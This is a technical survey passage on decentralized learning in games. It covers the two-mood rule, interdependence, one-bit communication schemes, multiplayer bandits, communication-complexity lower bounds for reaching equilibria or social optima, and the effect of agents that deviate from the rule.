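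Average testing doesn't extend to three players. Arieli and Babichenko give a game in which several profiles pay two players 4 each and the third nothing, while another profile pays all three 3. Once two players are earning 4, they don't move until one of their averages gets close to 4, and nothing the third player does affects them. The players then shift to a profile that favours a different pair, and these cycles grow ever longer. Their three averages add up to about 8, and repeatedly all three are below 3, when everyone would prefer the profile that pays 3 each. Longer sequences and slight changes to the payoffs don't help. Slight changes are enough for the two-mood rule because they make the game interdependent, so the third player can unsettle the other two. If ε is small enough, the players then spend nearly all their time at the social optimum, the profile that pays about 3 each.

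## What payoffs must reveal and what a little communication adds

The two-mood rule leads agents to the social optimum if the game is interdependent. Agents who can't see one another's actions can detect them only through their own payoffs, and in some games the payoffs don't reveal them. No completely uncoupled rule reaches the optimum in all finite games. But agents can make up for this missing information if each communicates one bit per round.

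### Interdependence

Stated exactly, a game is interdependent if, for every profile $a$ and every group $J$ that includes at least one agent but not all of them, there are an agent $i$ outside the group and alternative actions $a'_J$ for its members such that

$$U_i(a'_J, a_{-J}) \ne U_i(a_J, a_{-J}).$$

Everyone outside the group keeps the same actions, $a_{-J}$. The group only needs to be able to affect at least one outsider, and its members may have to change their actions together to do so. Without this condition, discontent may not spread to everyone.

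Any game in which no agent gets the same payoff at two different profiles is interdependent. Payoffs drawn independently at random from a continuous range have this property with probability one. Games with a regular structure usually have many ties but can still be interdependent. Suppose three drivers choose between two roads, and the delay on a road is the number of drivers on it. The eight profiles contain 24 individual delays but only three different values. The game is still interdependent, because a driver who switches roads changes the number of cars on both, which changes every other driver's delay.

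Now suppose there are three such drivers in one city and three in another. This game is not interdependent, since nothing the drivers in one city do affects anyone in the other. That is harmless here, because the game within each city is interdependent, and the two-mood rule leads its drivers to the best profile for that city. Total welfare is the sum of the two cities' welfare, so the six drivers are also at the social optimum. Influence that runs in only one direction is more of a problem.

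### A game that defeats every completely uncoupled rule

Marden and colleagues give the following example:

| | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays A | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
| Row agent plays B | 1/4, 0 | 1/4, 3/4 |

The social optimum is (B,B), with welfare 1. The next best profile is (A,A), with welfare 3/4. But the row agent earns 1/2 from A and 1/4 from B whatever the column agent does, so it can't tell this game from one in which it is alone and chooses between 1/2 and 1/4.

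This is enough to prove that no completely uncoupled rule leads agents to the social optimum in every finite game. If there were such a rule, an agent following it in the one-agent game would have to play A nearly all the time, because A is the optimum there. In the two-agent game, the row agent gets the same payoff from each action as it would alone, so the rule would make it behave the same way. It would play A nearly all the time, and the agents would hardly ever play (B,B).

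Telling the row agent that another agent is playing would not help. Swapping the column agent's payoffs of 1/4 and 3/4 moves the optimum to (A,A), with a welfare of 5/4. To reach the optimum, the row agent would have to play B nearly always in the original game and A nearly always in the new one, but its observations are the same in both. If ε is small enough, the two-mood rule leads the agents to (A,A) in both games, which is optimal only in the new one.

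Marden and colleagues' proposition says that no "uncoupled" rule works in all finite games, but the argument covers only completely uncoupled rules. An uncoupled row agent also sees the column agent's actions, which may differ between the two games. The column agent could even use its actions to spell out its payoffs in a code. If all agents did this to more and more decimal places, they could all work out the same social optimum and play it between announcements. This is hardly learning in the usual sense, but it satisfies the definition of an uncoupled rule. (It does require every agent to have at least two actions, since an agent with only one can't announce anything.)

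The one-way influence in this example can also arise in a wind farm, where the turbines at the back may have no effect on the one in front. Like the row agent, the front turbine then can't tell from its own power output that slowing down would help the others. *A Distributed Learning Algorithm with Bit-valued Communications for Multi-agent Welfare Optimization* (Menon and Baras, 2013) points out that wind farms need not be interdependent. The theorem about the two-mood rule may therefore not apply to the problem that motivated it.

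### When noise hides the other agents

Random disturbances can also hide what others do, even when their actions do affect an agent's payoff. Ramesh and colleagues' version of the two-mood rule, in which content agents ignore payoff changes of up to $\rho$, therefore needs a stricter form of interdependence. With $w$ for the current disturbance, the condition becomes

$$|U_i(a'_J, a_{-J}, w') - U_i(a_J, a_{-J}, w)| > \rho$$

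for some agent $i$ outside the group, some actions $a'_J$ and some disturbance $w'$.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches actions changes the other's payoff by 0.5 or 0.6, so the game would still satisfy the condition even if noise changed payoffs by up to 0.4. But in heavy traffic, one more car hardly changes anyone's delay, so a little noise is enough to hide its effect.

Even when the condition holds, the rule selects a profile by its welfare $W^*$ under the most favourable disturbance, and that profile's average welfare can be as low as $W^* - n\rho$. In Ramesh and colleagues' two-agent simulation, the agents' benchmark actions formed the best profile in about 97% of a million rounds. The simulation could not have revealed a gap between most favourable and average welfare, though, because the disturbances only moved payoff from one agent to the other and never changed any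 profile's welfare.

### Telling others about one's mood

Menon and Baras add one bit of communication to the two-mood rule. After each round, every agent broadcasts whether it is content. If a content agent hears that another is discontent, it stays content with probability $\varepsilon^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant, and otherwise starts searching too. Messages can therefore spread discontent even where payoffs can't.

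To determine which messages are necessary, Menon and Baras draw two kinds of arrows between agents. A payoff arrow runs from agent $j$ to agent $i$ if $j$ can change $i$'s payoff by changing only its own action. A message arrow runs from $j$ to $i$ if $i$ can hear $j$'s broadcasts. They replace interdependence with the requirement that, at every action profile, a path of arrows of either kind leads from each agent to every other.

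The proof changes only in the step showing that discontent can spread to every agent. Whenever some agents are discontent and others content, an arrow leads from a discontent agent to a content one. The discontent agent can then make the other discontent by changing the other's payoff or sending it a message, and this continues until everyone is discontent. The argument about resistances then works as before, so if ε falls slowly enough, the probability that the agents play a social optimum tends to 1.

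In the counterexample, one message link from the column agent to the row agent is enough. The row agent then starts searching when the column agent does, and the two have to settle on a profile together. With ε = 0.01, the probability that both accept a profile when they try it is 0.010 for (B,B) and 0.003 for (A,A). The row agent is less willing to accept 1/4 at (B,B) than 1/2 at (A,A), but the column agent's greater willingness to accept 3/4 at (B,B) outweighs this.

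Menon and Baras simulate a similar case with three agents who minimise their total cost. Agent 3's cost is 1/4 for action $l$ and 1/10 for action $h$, whatever the others do. The total is lowest, at 9/20, when all three play $l$. Without messages, agent 3 settled on $h$ and the others settled on the best actions given that choice, for a total of 3/5. (The paper gives 2/5, but the three costs add up to 3/5.) With a single communication link from agent 1 to agent 3, all three settled on $l$.

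Where the communication links go also affects speed. In simulations with ten agents in a ring, each affecting only the next one, Menon and Baras found that messages worked best when they ran in the opposite direction to the payoff effects. In a wind farm, turbines at the back would send messages to those in front.

More influence through payoffs can make the outcome worse. In another simulation, each of ten agents had a payoff that averaged its own action with those of its neighbours. Total welfare depended on the actions in the same way however many neighbours were included. The agents spent 94% of the run at the best profile with one neighbour on each side, but only 44% with five on each side. One likely reason is that a single experiment unsettles more agents when more of them notice it.

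Ramesh and colleagues used mood broadcasts in a simulation of ten motorway on-ramps near Grenoble. Each ramp either controlled the traffic at its own entrance or coordinated with the next ramp downstream, and demand varied with the day of the week. The ramps tried 36 of the 1,024 profiles and then played one of them for 890 of the 1,000 rounds. Travel times were 31% lower than without coordination.

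However, this result is weak evidence for the learning rule. Content ramps experimented with probability $10^{-40}$, so in practice they never did. They also ignored 99.95% of broadcasts that another ramp was discontent. The simulation was essentially a random search that stopped once every ramp had accepted its payoff. It found a good profile, but it doesn't show that the broadcasts helped or that the ramps would have left a bad profile if they had settled on one.

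### Counting the rounds that satisfied everyone

A bit can also carry information about an agent's latest payoff. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-Bit Feedback*, use such bits in a rule without moods or benchmarks, which they call SBC-PE. It has two phases:

- For $K$ rounds, every agent plays actions at random. After receiving a payoff $u$, it broadcasts a 1 with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$ and a 0 otherwise. If all agents broadcast a 1, each adds one to its count for the action it has just played.
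- From then on, every agent plays the action with its highest count.

(Agents can also have different weights in the total, or a minimum payoff below which they always send a 0.)

The agents choose their bits independently, so the probability that they all send a 1 after playing $a$ is

$$\prod_i \varepsilon^{1-U_i(a)} = \varepsilon^{\,n-W(a)}.$$

Discontent agents under the two-mood rule all accept the profile $a$ with this same probability. Here, though, agents only keep count and don't have to stay at a profile after accepting it. Their combined counts favour the profile with the highest welfare.

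The table shows what happens in the counterexample with ε = 0.0016, when neither agent has a minimum payoff.

| Profile | Welfare | Probability that both send a 1 | Share of all rounds in which both send a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (B,B) | 1 | 0.0016 | 80% |
| (A,A) | 0.75 | 0.00032 | 16% |
| (A,B) | 0.5 | 0.000064 | 3% |
| (B,A) | 0.25 | 0.000013 | 1% |

Both agents send a 1 in the same round about once every 2,000 rounds. After 100,000 rounds, the row agent has counted about 50 such rounds and played B in about 40 of them. It therefore commits to B, even though B has always given it a lower payoff than A. The impossibility proof doesn't apply, because the column agent's bits affect the row agent's counts.

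The agents see only their own actions, so each counts those rather than whole profiles. When there are several social optima, the actions with the highest counts may not form an optimum together. Suppose three radios share a channel, and welfare is highest when exactly one of them transmits. Each radio is silent in two of the three best profiles, so its count is likely to be highest for silence. All three may then commit to silence, which is not a social optimum.

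Kiremitci and colleagues therefore assume that the social optimum is unique. They also require ε to be small enough for the optimum to account for more than half of the rounds in which everyone sends a 1. With $M$ profiles and a gap of $\Delta$ between the highest and second-highest welfare, this is certain if

$$\varepsilon < M^{-1/\Delta},$$

which is 1/256 in the counterexample. If agents could see the whole profile, they could count profiles directly, and neither assumption would be necessary.

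Under these assumptions, the rule works in any finite game, interdependent or not. If the agents explore for long enough, the expected welfare they lose over $T$ rounds compared with the social optimum grows only in proportion to $\log T$. Kiremitci and colleagues call this loss regret, whereas the regret discussed earlier measures how much an individual agent could have gained by playing a different action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players with low individual regret end up defecting, but they must cooperate to keep the welfare loss low.

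The guarantee is less useful if the best two profiles have nearly equal welfare. To choose ε and $K$, the designer has to know roughly how large the gap is. With ten agents, two actions each and a gap of 0.1, the condition requires ε to be below about $10^{-30}$. Even if every agent earned 0.9 at the optimum, all ten would then send a 1 at that profile only about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. A larger ε may still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

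Kiremitci and colleagues also ran the two-mood rule in a simulated game with ten agents and random payoffs. Even with the best ε they tried, the agents spent a negligible share of $10^{10}$ rounds at the social optimum, and average welfare was about 11% below it. SBC-PE did find the optimum. This is only one game, but it shows that agents following a rule with a guarantee for vanishing ε may still spend little time at the optimum in a run of realistic length.

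### Passing bits through an unreliable network

SBC-PE requires every agent to hear every other agent in every round. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) requires only that neighbours exchange messages, and it allows the links between them to fail.

Each bit refers to the profile played in a single round, so agents can't average the bits they receive over time. Instead, each agent keeps a table of everyone's bits from the last $m$ rounds, with blanks for those it hasn't received. It sends the whole table to the neighbours it can currently reach and uses their tables to fill in its blanks, so bits can travel across the network in several steps. When a round is about to drop out of the table, the agent decides whether everyone sent a 1 in that round and, if so, counts the action it played then. If successive versions of the table disagree,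 it follows the majority.

Deeper tables make it more likely that every bit arrives in time. Suppose any two of $n$ agents have a link with probability $p$ in each round. The probability that an agent hears from all the others within $m$ rounds is at least

$$q = \big(1-(1-p)^m\big)^{n-1}.$$

For seven agents and $p = 0.2$, this is 1.4% with $m = 3$ and 9% with $m = 5$. These figures are pessimistic because they count only direct links. The welfare loss still grows like $\log T$, but the exploration phase in the theorem lengthens in proportion to $1/q^2$.

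The proof considers only rounds for which the agent has everyone's bits, so it seems to leave out one kind of mistake. An agent that hasn't received all the bits goes by those it has, so it may count a round in which someone it didn't hear from sent a 0.

Kiremitci and Sayin tested the rule on a game with random payoffs, seven agents and three actions per agent, which gives 2,187 action profiles. In each of 50 runs, they drew a sparse network in which some messages needed three or four steps to arrive. Every link also failed 10% of the time. Over a million rounds, agents with $m = 5$ did almost as well as agents who could all hear one another. With $m = 3$, some bits never arrived, and the agents were slower and less consistent but still reached the social optimum. The theorem assumes that any two agents have some chance of a direct link, so it doesn't strictly cover this test.

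The same method can select the best pure equilibrium instead. Each agent then keeps one main action for a longer phase, occasionally tries others, and sends a 1 only if its main action was close to a best reply. These trials slightly distort the other agents' payoffs, which adds a loss proportional to the length of the run. In the test, a million phases of 250 rounds each took 250 million rounds.

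Kiremitci and Sayin did not compare their rule with the two-mood rule or Pradelski and Young's, arguing that a random game might not satisfy those rules' assumptions. This reason is weak, because a game whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range is almost certain to be interdependent.

### Passing payoffs to neighbours

Counting doesn't work for continuous actions such as transmission power, because there are infinitely many of them. In *Cooperative Multi-player Bandit Optimization* (2020), Bistritz and Bambos have players exchange payoff values instead of bits.

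Each player slightly varies its action at random, as in the dampened gradient process. In the simplest case, it plays $x_i + \delta Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. If it then learns player $m$'s payoff $U_m$, it can compute $Z_i U_m/\delta$. The other players' variations average out, and the expected value of this number is close to

$$\frac{U_m(x_i+\delta) - U_m(x_i-\delta)}{2\delta},$$

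the rate at which player $i$'s action changes player $m$'s payoff. A player that used only its own payoff would move towards higher payoffs for itself, which can lead to a Nash equilibrium with low welfare. By adding up these estimates for all players, it moves towards higher welfare.

The players never have all the payoffs from one round, however. In each round, a player broadcasts some of the payoffs it knows, labelled with their owner and age, to its current neighbours. After a fixed delay, it uses whichever payoffs from that round have reached it. Nearby players' payoffs arrive more often, which would lead the player to favour its neighbours. To correct for this, it divides each payoff by the share of rounds in which it receives that player's payoff. If it hears from someone in a tenth of the rounds, it multiplies their payoffs by ten.

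This method doesn't require interdependence, but information about each player's payoffs must eventually reach every other player. The network need not be connected in any single round, as long as the links that appear over time connect everyone. Payoffs must also be smooth functions of the actions. The actions then converge with probability one to points where, to a first approximation, no small change would raise welfare. These may be only local optima, but if welfare is a concave function of the actions, the players reach the social optimum.

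Bistritz and Bambos tested the method on eight players sharing four resources. The payoff formulas give a total of 3.2 at the Nash equilibrium, where players overuse the resources, and 6.9 at the optimum. In 1,000 runs of 300,000 rounds, each player broadcast only one payoff value per round. Average welfare soon exceeded the equilibrium level and then approached the optimum.

### A state that everyone can see

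In the rules so far, agents play the same game in every round, but often today's actions affect tomorrow's situation. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) studies agents who all see a common state, which changes with their actions and with chance. They see their own actions and costs but not each other's actions, and they send no messages. In one example, many small air jets on a surface push an object around. An overhead camera shows the object's position to all the jets' controllers, and each controller ignores the others.

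Each agent now has to learn a policy, which assigns an action to every state. All agents keep their policies fixed for a long phase, apart from occasional random actions, so each agent faces a decision problem that doesn't change during the phase. It can therefore use Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the long-run cost of each action in each state. At the end of the phase, each agent adds up the estimated costs of its policy to get a score.

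The agent then compares this score with its best score from a limited number of recent phases. If the new score is about as good, the agent usually keeps its policy or switches to a better reply, and rarely picks a new policy at random. If the score is worse, it picks one at random much more often. The agent forgets old scores because they are estimates, and one that was too high could otherwise remain as a benchmark that no policy can match.

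With suitable settings and long enough phases, the probability that the agents are using an optimal combination of policies eventually stays above any chosen level below 1. Earlier guarantees of this kind required agents to see each other's actions, use an explicit coordination mechanism, or play in an environment whose state doesn't change.

Even with a shared state, Yongacoglu and colleagues need an assumption in place of interdependence. They assume a common-interest game, in which the same policies are best for every agent, so an agent can recognise an optimum from its own costs alone. The coordination game in which both players earn 50 at (B,B) meets this condition, but the Prisoner's Dilemma does not, because each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. The counterexample in which the row agent prefers A also fails the condition.

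The number of policies also grows quickly with the number of states. Yongacoglu and colleagues first analyse an idealised version in which agents know whether their policies are optimal. If agent $i$ has $N_i$ policies and picks one at random with probability $\gamma_i$ at an optimum and $\kappa_i$ elsewhere, the agents are at an optimum for at least a share

$$\frac{P}{P + \sum_i \gamma_i}, \qquad P = \prod_i \frac{\kappa_i}{N_i},$$

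of the phases in the long run. Suppose two agents have two actions each, and $\kappa_i = 0.5$. With three states, each has eight policies, and the bound guarantees 99% if they explore about once in 50,000 phases at an optimum. With ten states, each has 1,024 policies, and they could explore only about once in 800 million phases.

Agents can do better if they know in advance what costs to aim for. Suppose each agent has a fixed cost target that it meets under every optimal combination of policies and misses under all others. If the agents gradually stop exploring when they meet their targets, and the phases are long enough, their policies converge almost surely to an optimal combination.

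## How long it takes to reach an efficient outcome

Most rules that reach a Nash equilibrium or a social optimum rely on random search, and the time they need grows exponentially with the number of agents. Hart and Mansour (2010), in *How Long to Equilibrium?*, proved that every uncoupled rule for reaching a Nash equilibrium takes exponentially long in some games. Babichenko (2014), in *How long to Pareto efficiency?*, proved similar bounds for efficient outcomes.

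### Counting the bits that agents must exchange

An uncoupled agent has to learn about the others' payoffs from their actions. If each agent has two actions, an action conveys at most one bit. So if finding an outcome takes at least $B$ bits in total, $n$ agents need at least $B/n$ rounds. Conitzer and Sandholm first used this argument in 2004, for two-player games.

Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, provides values for $B$. It studies how many bits several parties, each holding part of the input, must exchange in the worst case using the best possible method. The parties can compute as much as they like between messages and agree beforehand on what every message means. They can also cooperate fully, so the bounds don't depend on the agents' incentives. The bounds also cover completely uncoupled agents, who have even less information.

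The standard hard problem is disjointness. Alice and Bob each have a list of items from the same catalogue of $N$ items and want to know whether any item is on both lists. In the worst case they need $N$ bits, which is as many as Alice would use to send her whole list, with one bit for each item in the catalogue.

### Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium

Hart and Mansour's proof for pure equilibria turns disjointness into a game. The proof already appears in the conference version, *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (2007). The catalogue consists of the $2^n$ action profiles of $n$ agents with two actions each. Alice simulates half the agents and Bob the other half. At a profile on Alice's list, each of her agents earns 2. At any other profile, two of her agents play Matching Pennies against each other for a payoff of 1, and the loser gains by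 switching. Bob's agents follow the same rules with his list.

A profile is therefore a pure equilibrium exactly when it is on both lists. Alice and Bob can each work out their own agents' payoffs from their own list, so if the agents had a quick way to find a pure equilibrium or establish that there is none, Alice and Bob could use it to solve disjointness. The agents must therefore exchange at least $2^n$ bits, which takes at least $2^n/n$ rounds, or about 36 million rounds for 30 agents.

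The number of bits agents must exchange can grow exponentially with the number of agents, n, even when a pure equilibrium is guaranteed to exist. Hart and Mansour prove a lower bound of order $2^{n/2}$ bits for agents with four actions each, in games where agents always reach a pure equilibrium if they keep improving one at a time. Exponential growth also occurs in random games, not only in specially constructed ones. If a coin toss decides which action is better for each agent against each combination of the others' actions, the expected number of bits is of order $2^n$. Rules that use randomness face similar bounds.

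For mixed equilibria, the proof uses an $n$-player version of Jordan's game, in which player 1 again has to keep another player indifferent. To do so, player 1 must play one of its actions with probability $1/(2-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average of $2^{n-2}$ numbers in player 2's payoff function. Each number is either 0 or the reciprocal of a prime, and the primes are all different, so no two combinations of values have the same average. There are $2^{2^{n-2}}$ combinations, and each requires a different probability from player 1, who starts with the same information in every case. Telling player 1 which combination applies therefore takes at least $2^{n-2}$ bits.

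Correlated equilibrium needs only polynomially many bits. In Hart and Mansour's procedure, all agents run the same algorithm, due to Christos Papadimitriou, which proposes mixed strategies for everyone at each step. Each agent calculates its own expected payoff from the proposal and broadcasts it. For integer payoffs, the total number of bits is polynomial in the number of agents and the length of the payoffs. The payoff functions are as large as before, so their size alone can't explain the exponential bounds for Nash equilibrium. (The calculations can still be enormous, because an expected payoff may be an average over all $2^n$ profiles, but communication complexity doesn't count them.)

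### Approximate equilibria

These methods don't work for approximate Nash equilibria, which always exist and have short descriptions. How much communication agents need to find one was still an open question when *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) appeared. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) settled it by showing that for a small enough constant error, even agents with two actions each need a number of bits that grows exponentially with $n$.

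The same work shows that two players with $N$ actions each must exchange a number of bits that grows at least as fast as some power of $N$. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) raised this power to nearly 2. Since a payoff matrix has $N^2$ entries, no method can use far fewer bits in the worst case than it takes for one player to send its whole matrix to the other.

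Potential games are no easier in general. *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2020) constructs potential games with 30 actions per player in which finding even a mixed equilibrium requires looking up exponentially many payoffs, and then derives bounds on communication.

Agents can still find an approximate correlated equilibrium with little communication. Ko and Schvartzman (2017), in *Bounds for the Communication Complexity of Two-Player Approximate Correlated Equilibria*, give a procedure that takes about $nm/\varepsilon^2$ bits, ignoring logarithmic factors, for $n$ agents with $m$ actions each and an error of $\varepsilon$. They also show that the number of bits must grow at least in proportion to $n$. But these bounds are for finding some correlated equilibrium, which may have low welfare.

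### Efficient outcomes

Disjointness also shows why the social optimum is hard to find. Suppose agent 1 earns 1 at every profile on its list and 0 elsewhere, agent 2 does the same with its own list, and everyone else always earns 0. Welfare is 2 at a profile on both lists and at most 1 at any other. Once the agents find a social optimum, agents 1 and 2 can tell whether their lists overlap by each announcing whether that profile is on its list. Finding the optimum must therefore take almost $2^n$ bits.

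Only agents 1 and 2 have any information to share, and together they send two bits per round. They could also simply announce their complete lists, which would take $2^n$ rounds. For the best deterministic rule, the worst case in this family of games is therefore

$$2^{n-1} - 1 \;\le\; \text{number of rounds} \;\le\; 2^n.$$

Babichenko proves lower and upper bounds on the number of rounds needed to reach the social optimum, and the ratio between them tends to 1 as the number of agents grows. With 50 agents, the lower bound is about $6 \times 10^{14}$ rounds, or 18 million years at one round per second.

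Agents don't save much time by settling for a fairly good profile. If the two lists overlap, any profile with more than half the optimal welfare must be on both, so it is just as hard to find. The best correlated equilibrium is also just as hard to find, because a profile on both lists gives every agent its maximum payoff and is therefore an equilibrium. Agents also save little time if they only have to play the optimum in most rounds, without knowing it. Someone simulating them could take the profile they play late in the run and check it against both lists with two more bits.

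Babichenko's other bound shows that, in the worst case, uncoupled agents also need exponentially many rounds to reach an outcome that is both Pareto efficient and individually rational (each agent gets at least as much as it can guarantee itself). Pareto efficiency alone is often faster to reach. If agent 1 has a single favourite profile, it can communicate that profile in $n$ rounds, one bit per round, and everyone can then play it. The result is Pareto efficient because any change would make agent 1 worse off, but the other agents may get almost nothing.

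A small change to the game with two lists removes this shortcut. Agents 1 and 2 each get an extra action, opting out, that pays 1/2 whatever happens, and an agent that stays in earns nothing if the other opts out. Each can now guarantee itself 1/2, so agent 1 can't impose a profile that is only on its own list. Both opting out is individually rational, but it isn't efficient if the lists overlap, because a profile on both lists pays each of them 1. To reach an outcome that is both individually rational and efficient, the agents again have to find such a profile.

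A similar problem arises in auctions. Nisan and Segal (2002) show in *The Communication Complexity of Efficient Allocation Problems* that allocating $m$ objects to maximise total value can require communication exponential in $m$, because a buyer may value every bundle differently. With $k$ buyers, giving every object to the buyer who values the whole collection most guarantees at least $1/k$ of the maximum total value. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Nisan proved that guaranteeing any larger share requires a number of bits exponential in $m/k^2$.

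### Accuracy and waiting time in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The communication bounds matter when there are many agents. In the running example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could simply tell the other their four payoffs. The two-mood rule can be extremely slow even in this small game, because it needs such a small ε.

With $c = 2$, the stochastic potentials imply that, to leading order, the players' settled time at (A,A), (A,B), (B,A) and (B,B) is in the proportions 1, $\varepsilon^{0.2}$, $\varepsilon^{0.2}$ and $\varepsilon^{0.6}$, which gives (A,A) a share of

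$$\frac{1}{1 + 2\varepsilon^{0.2} + \varepsilon^{0.6}}.$$

Once settled, each player experiments with probability $\varepsilon^2$ per round, and one experiment usually ends the spell. A spell therefore lasts about $1/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds.

| Share of settled time at (A,A) | ε | Average length of a spell, in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| 75% | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{7}$ |
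| 90% | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 95% | $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | $3 \times 10^{15}$ |

These figures are rough estimates because they leave out the time players spend searching and the constant factors that make some profiles a little easier to reach than the powers of ε alone would imply. At ε = 0.01, the estimate of 54% is close to the numerical solution of 51%.

If the players are to be away from (A,A) for only a small share $\delta$ of the time, ε has to be about $(\delta/2)^5$. The length of a spell is then about

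$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{2}{\delta}\Big)^{10},$$

so halving $\delta$ makes spells roughly a thousand times longer. The exponent 10 is $c$ divided by the welfare gap between the best profile and the runner-up, here 2/0.2. Since $c$ must be at least $n$ to work in every game, ten agents with a gap of 0.1 would have an exponent of at least 100. Halving $\delta$ would then make spells about $10^{30}$ times longer.

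A good outcome can come much sooner, though. If both players start out discontent and ε is $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$, they first settle after about $10^8$ rounds, with about a 95% chance of settling on (A,A). In the other 5% of runs, they settle on a worse profile and stay there for about $3 \times 10^{15}$ rounds, which is about a hundred million years at one round per second.

### Players who compete for channels

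The exponential bounds allow for payoff functions in which each of the $2^n$ profiles has its own unrelated payoff. Real problems usually have more structure. In Bistritz and Leshem's wireless network, for example, a player's payoff depends only on which channel it uses and whether another player uses the same channel. With ten players and ten channels there are ten billion profiles, but 100 numbers describe all the expected payoffs. If the players could communicate, they could announce these numbers fairly quickly.

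This problem is called a multiplayer bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Each of $N$ players chooses one of $M \ge N$ "arms" (here, channels), and players who choose the same arm get nothing. Payoffs vary randomly around averages that may differ between players. Regret is the total welfare lost compared with the best assignment of players to arms, as it was for the rule with one-bit signals.

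The game isn't interdependent, because when two players collide, nobody on another channel can change their payoffs. Bistritz and Leshem therefore alter the two-mood rule so that a content player keeps its channel and reconsiders only after it earns zero or experiments. A discontent player can still make any content player reconsider by choosing the same channel, so discontent can spread.

Their algorithm divides time into epochs. In epoch $k$, the players spend $c_1 k^{\delta}$ rounds estimating their average payoffs and $c_2 k^{\delta}$ rounds searching with the altered rule. (The constant $\delta$ can be any positive number.) They then spend $c_3 2^k$ rounds repeating the action that each played most often during the search phases of roughly the last $k/2$ epochs. If ε is small enough, then for large enough $T$ the expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most

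$$4\mu_{\max}(c_1 + c_2)\,N\,\log_2^{1+\delta}\Big(\frac{T}{c_3} + 2\Big),$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest average payoff of any player on any channel.

The bound grows slowly because the last phase doubles in length each epoch, so the number of epochs grows only like $\log T$. If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are all 1,000 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the players spend about 21,000 of the first million rounds estimating and searching, and about 47,000 of the first billion.

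No algorithm can do much better, because even a single player facing unknown slot machines has regret of order $\log T$. If a group's algorithm could beat this limit, a lone player could beat it too by simulating the other players and running the same algorithm.

For a run of realistic length, the constants matter more than the logarithm. The theorem allows any positive $c_2$, but the players' most frequent actions are reliable only if the search phases are much longer than the time it takes for the starting point to stop affecting the search. If the phases are ten times too short at first and $\delta$ is 0.1, $k$ has to grow by a factor of ten billion before they are long enough. Epoch $k$ lasts more than $2^k$ rounds when $c_3$ is at least 1, so no realistic run would get that far. A designer therefore has to estimate roughly how long the search takes and choose $c_2$ accordingly.

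Recent work improves on these results under different assumptions. *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies players who can tell when they have collided. Its algorithm keeps both the group's regret and each player's regret close to the best possible, and communication grows only like $\log\log T$. *Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks* (Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) allows attackers to block channels. Payoffs again differ between players, who can send single bits during a number of rounds proportional to $\log T$. The regret is of order $\log^{1+\delta} T + W$, where $W$ is the number of rounds with an attack, so an attack adds little regret beyond the rounds in which it happens.

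A harder version lets an adversary fix the payoffs of all arms in advance, with no pattern for the players to learn. An arm is worth the same to whoever uses it, and a player who earns nothing can't tell whether it collided or chose a worthless arm. For two players, the best known regret was of order $T^{3/4}$, and the researchers who achieved it conjectured that nobody could get below $T^{2/3}$. Gan (2026), in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, refutes this with a strategy for $m$ players and $K$ arms whose regret is of order

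$$m^{3/2}\sqrt{KT}\,\log^2(KmT).$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on two players' regret over a million rounds falls from about 32,000 to about 1,000. The improvement is larger with more players, because the exponent of $T$ in the earlier bound rises towards 1 as the number of players grows. For ten players the exponent is 0.95, which gives a bound of about 500,000 for the same number of rounds.

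Gan's players communicate by colliding on purpose. The adversary can disrupt these messages by making arms worthless, since the receiver then earns nothing with or without a collision. But players lose nothing by missing a worthless arm, so delaying a message this way also reduces the regret the delay can cause.

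## When one agent does not follow the rule

The two-mood rule brings agents to the social optimum if they all follow it. Shah and Marden consider a single deviant agent that breaks the rule while the others follow it. A faulty deviant can keep the group away from the optimum, and a selfish one can steer the group towards an outcome it prefers. Shah and Marden also prove that no other completely uncoupled rule would be safe from such deviants in every interdependent game.

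### An agent that acts at random

Suppose the deviant picks an action uniformly at random in every round. The others' payoffs then keep changing, and a content agent whose payoff changes usually becomes discontent. Interdependence normally helps the group, but here it spreads discontent to everyone, because the deviant and any discontent agents can always change the payoff of someone who is still content. The deviant's random play then keeps them from settling. As ε goes to zero, the others are discontent nearly all the time, and the group plays every action profile equally often.

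In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would then earn 0.375 on average, for a welfare of 0.75. This is below the optimum of 1.0 but above the 0.4 from mutual defection. With ε = 0.01, the player who follows the rule is content in about 22% of rounds, in spells of about two rounds.

### An agent stuck on one action

A deviant that always plays the same action does less damage, because the other agents can still settle on a profile. But that profile may not be socially optimal, even if the deviant's action is the one it would play at the optimum.

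Suppose player 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is stuck on A. Player 2 then chooses between a payoff of 0.5 from A and 0.8 from B, as if it were alone. It accepts 0.8 more readily, so it ends up playing B nearly all the time, which leaves player 1 with nothing. If player 1 followed the rule, it would become discontent in response and start searching. A stuck agent doesn't react to its payoff, so that payoff has no influence on what the others do.

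More generally, the others play a smaller game in which the deviant's action is fixed. If that smaller game is interdependent, they maximise the sum of their own payoffs, which Shah and Marden call residual welfare. In a wind farm, the turbines upwind of a stuck turbine would stop leaving extra wind for it, even though it still produces power.

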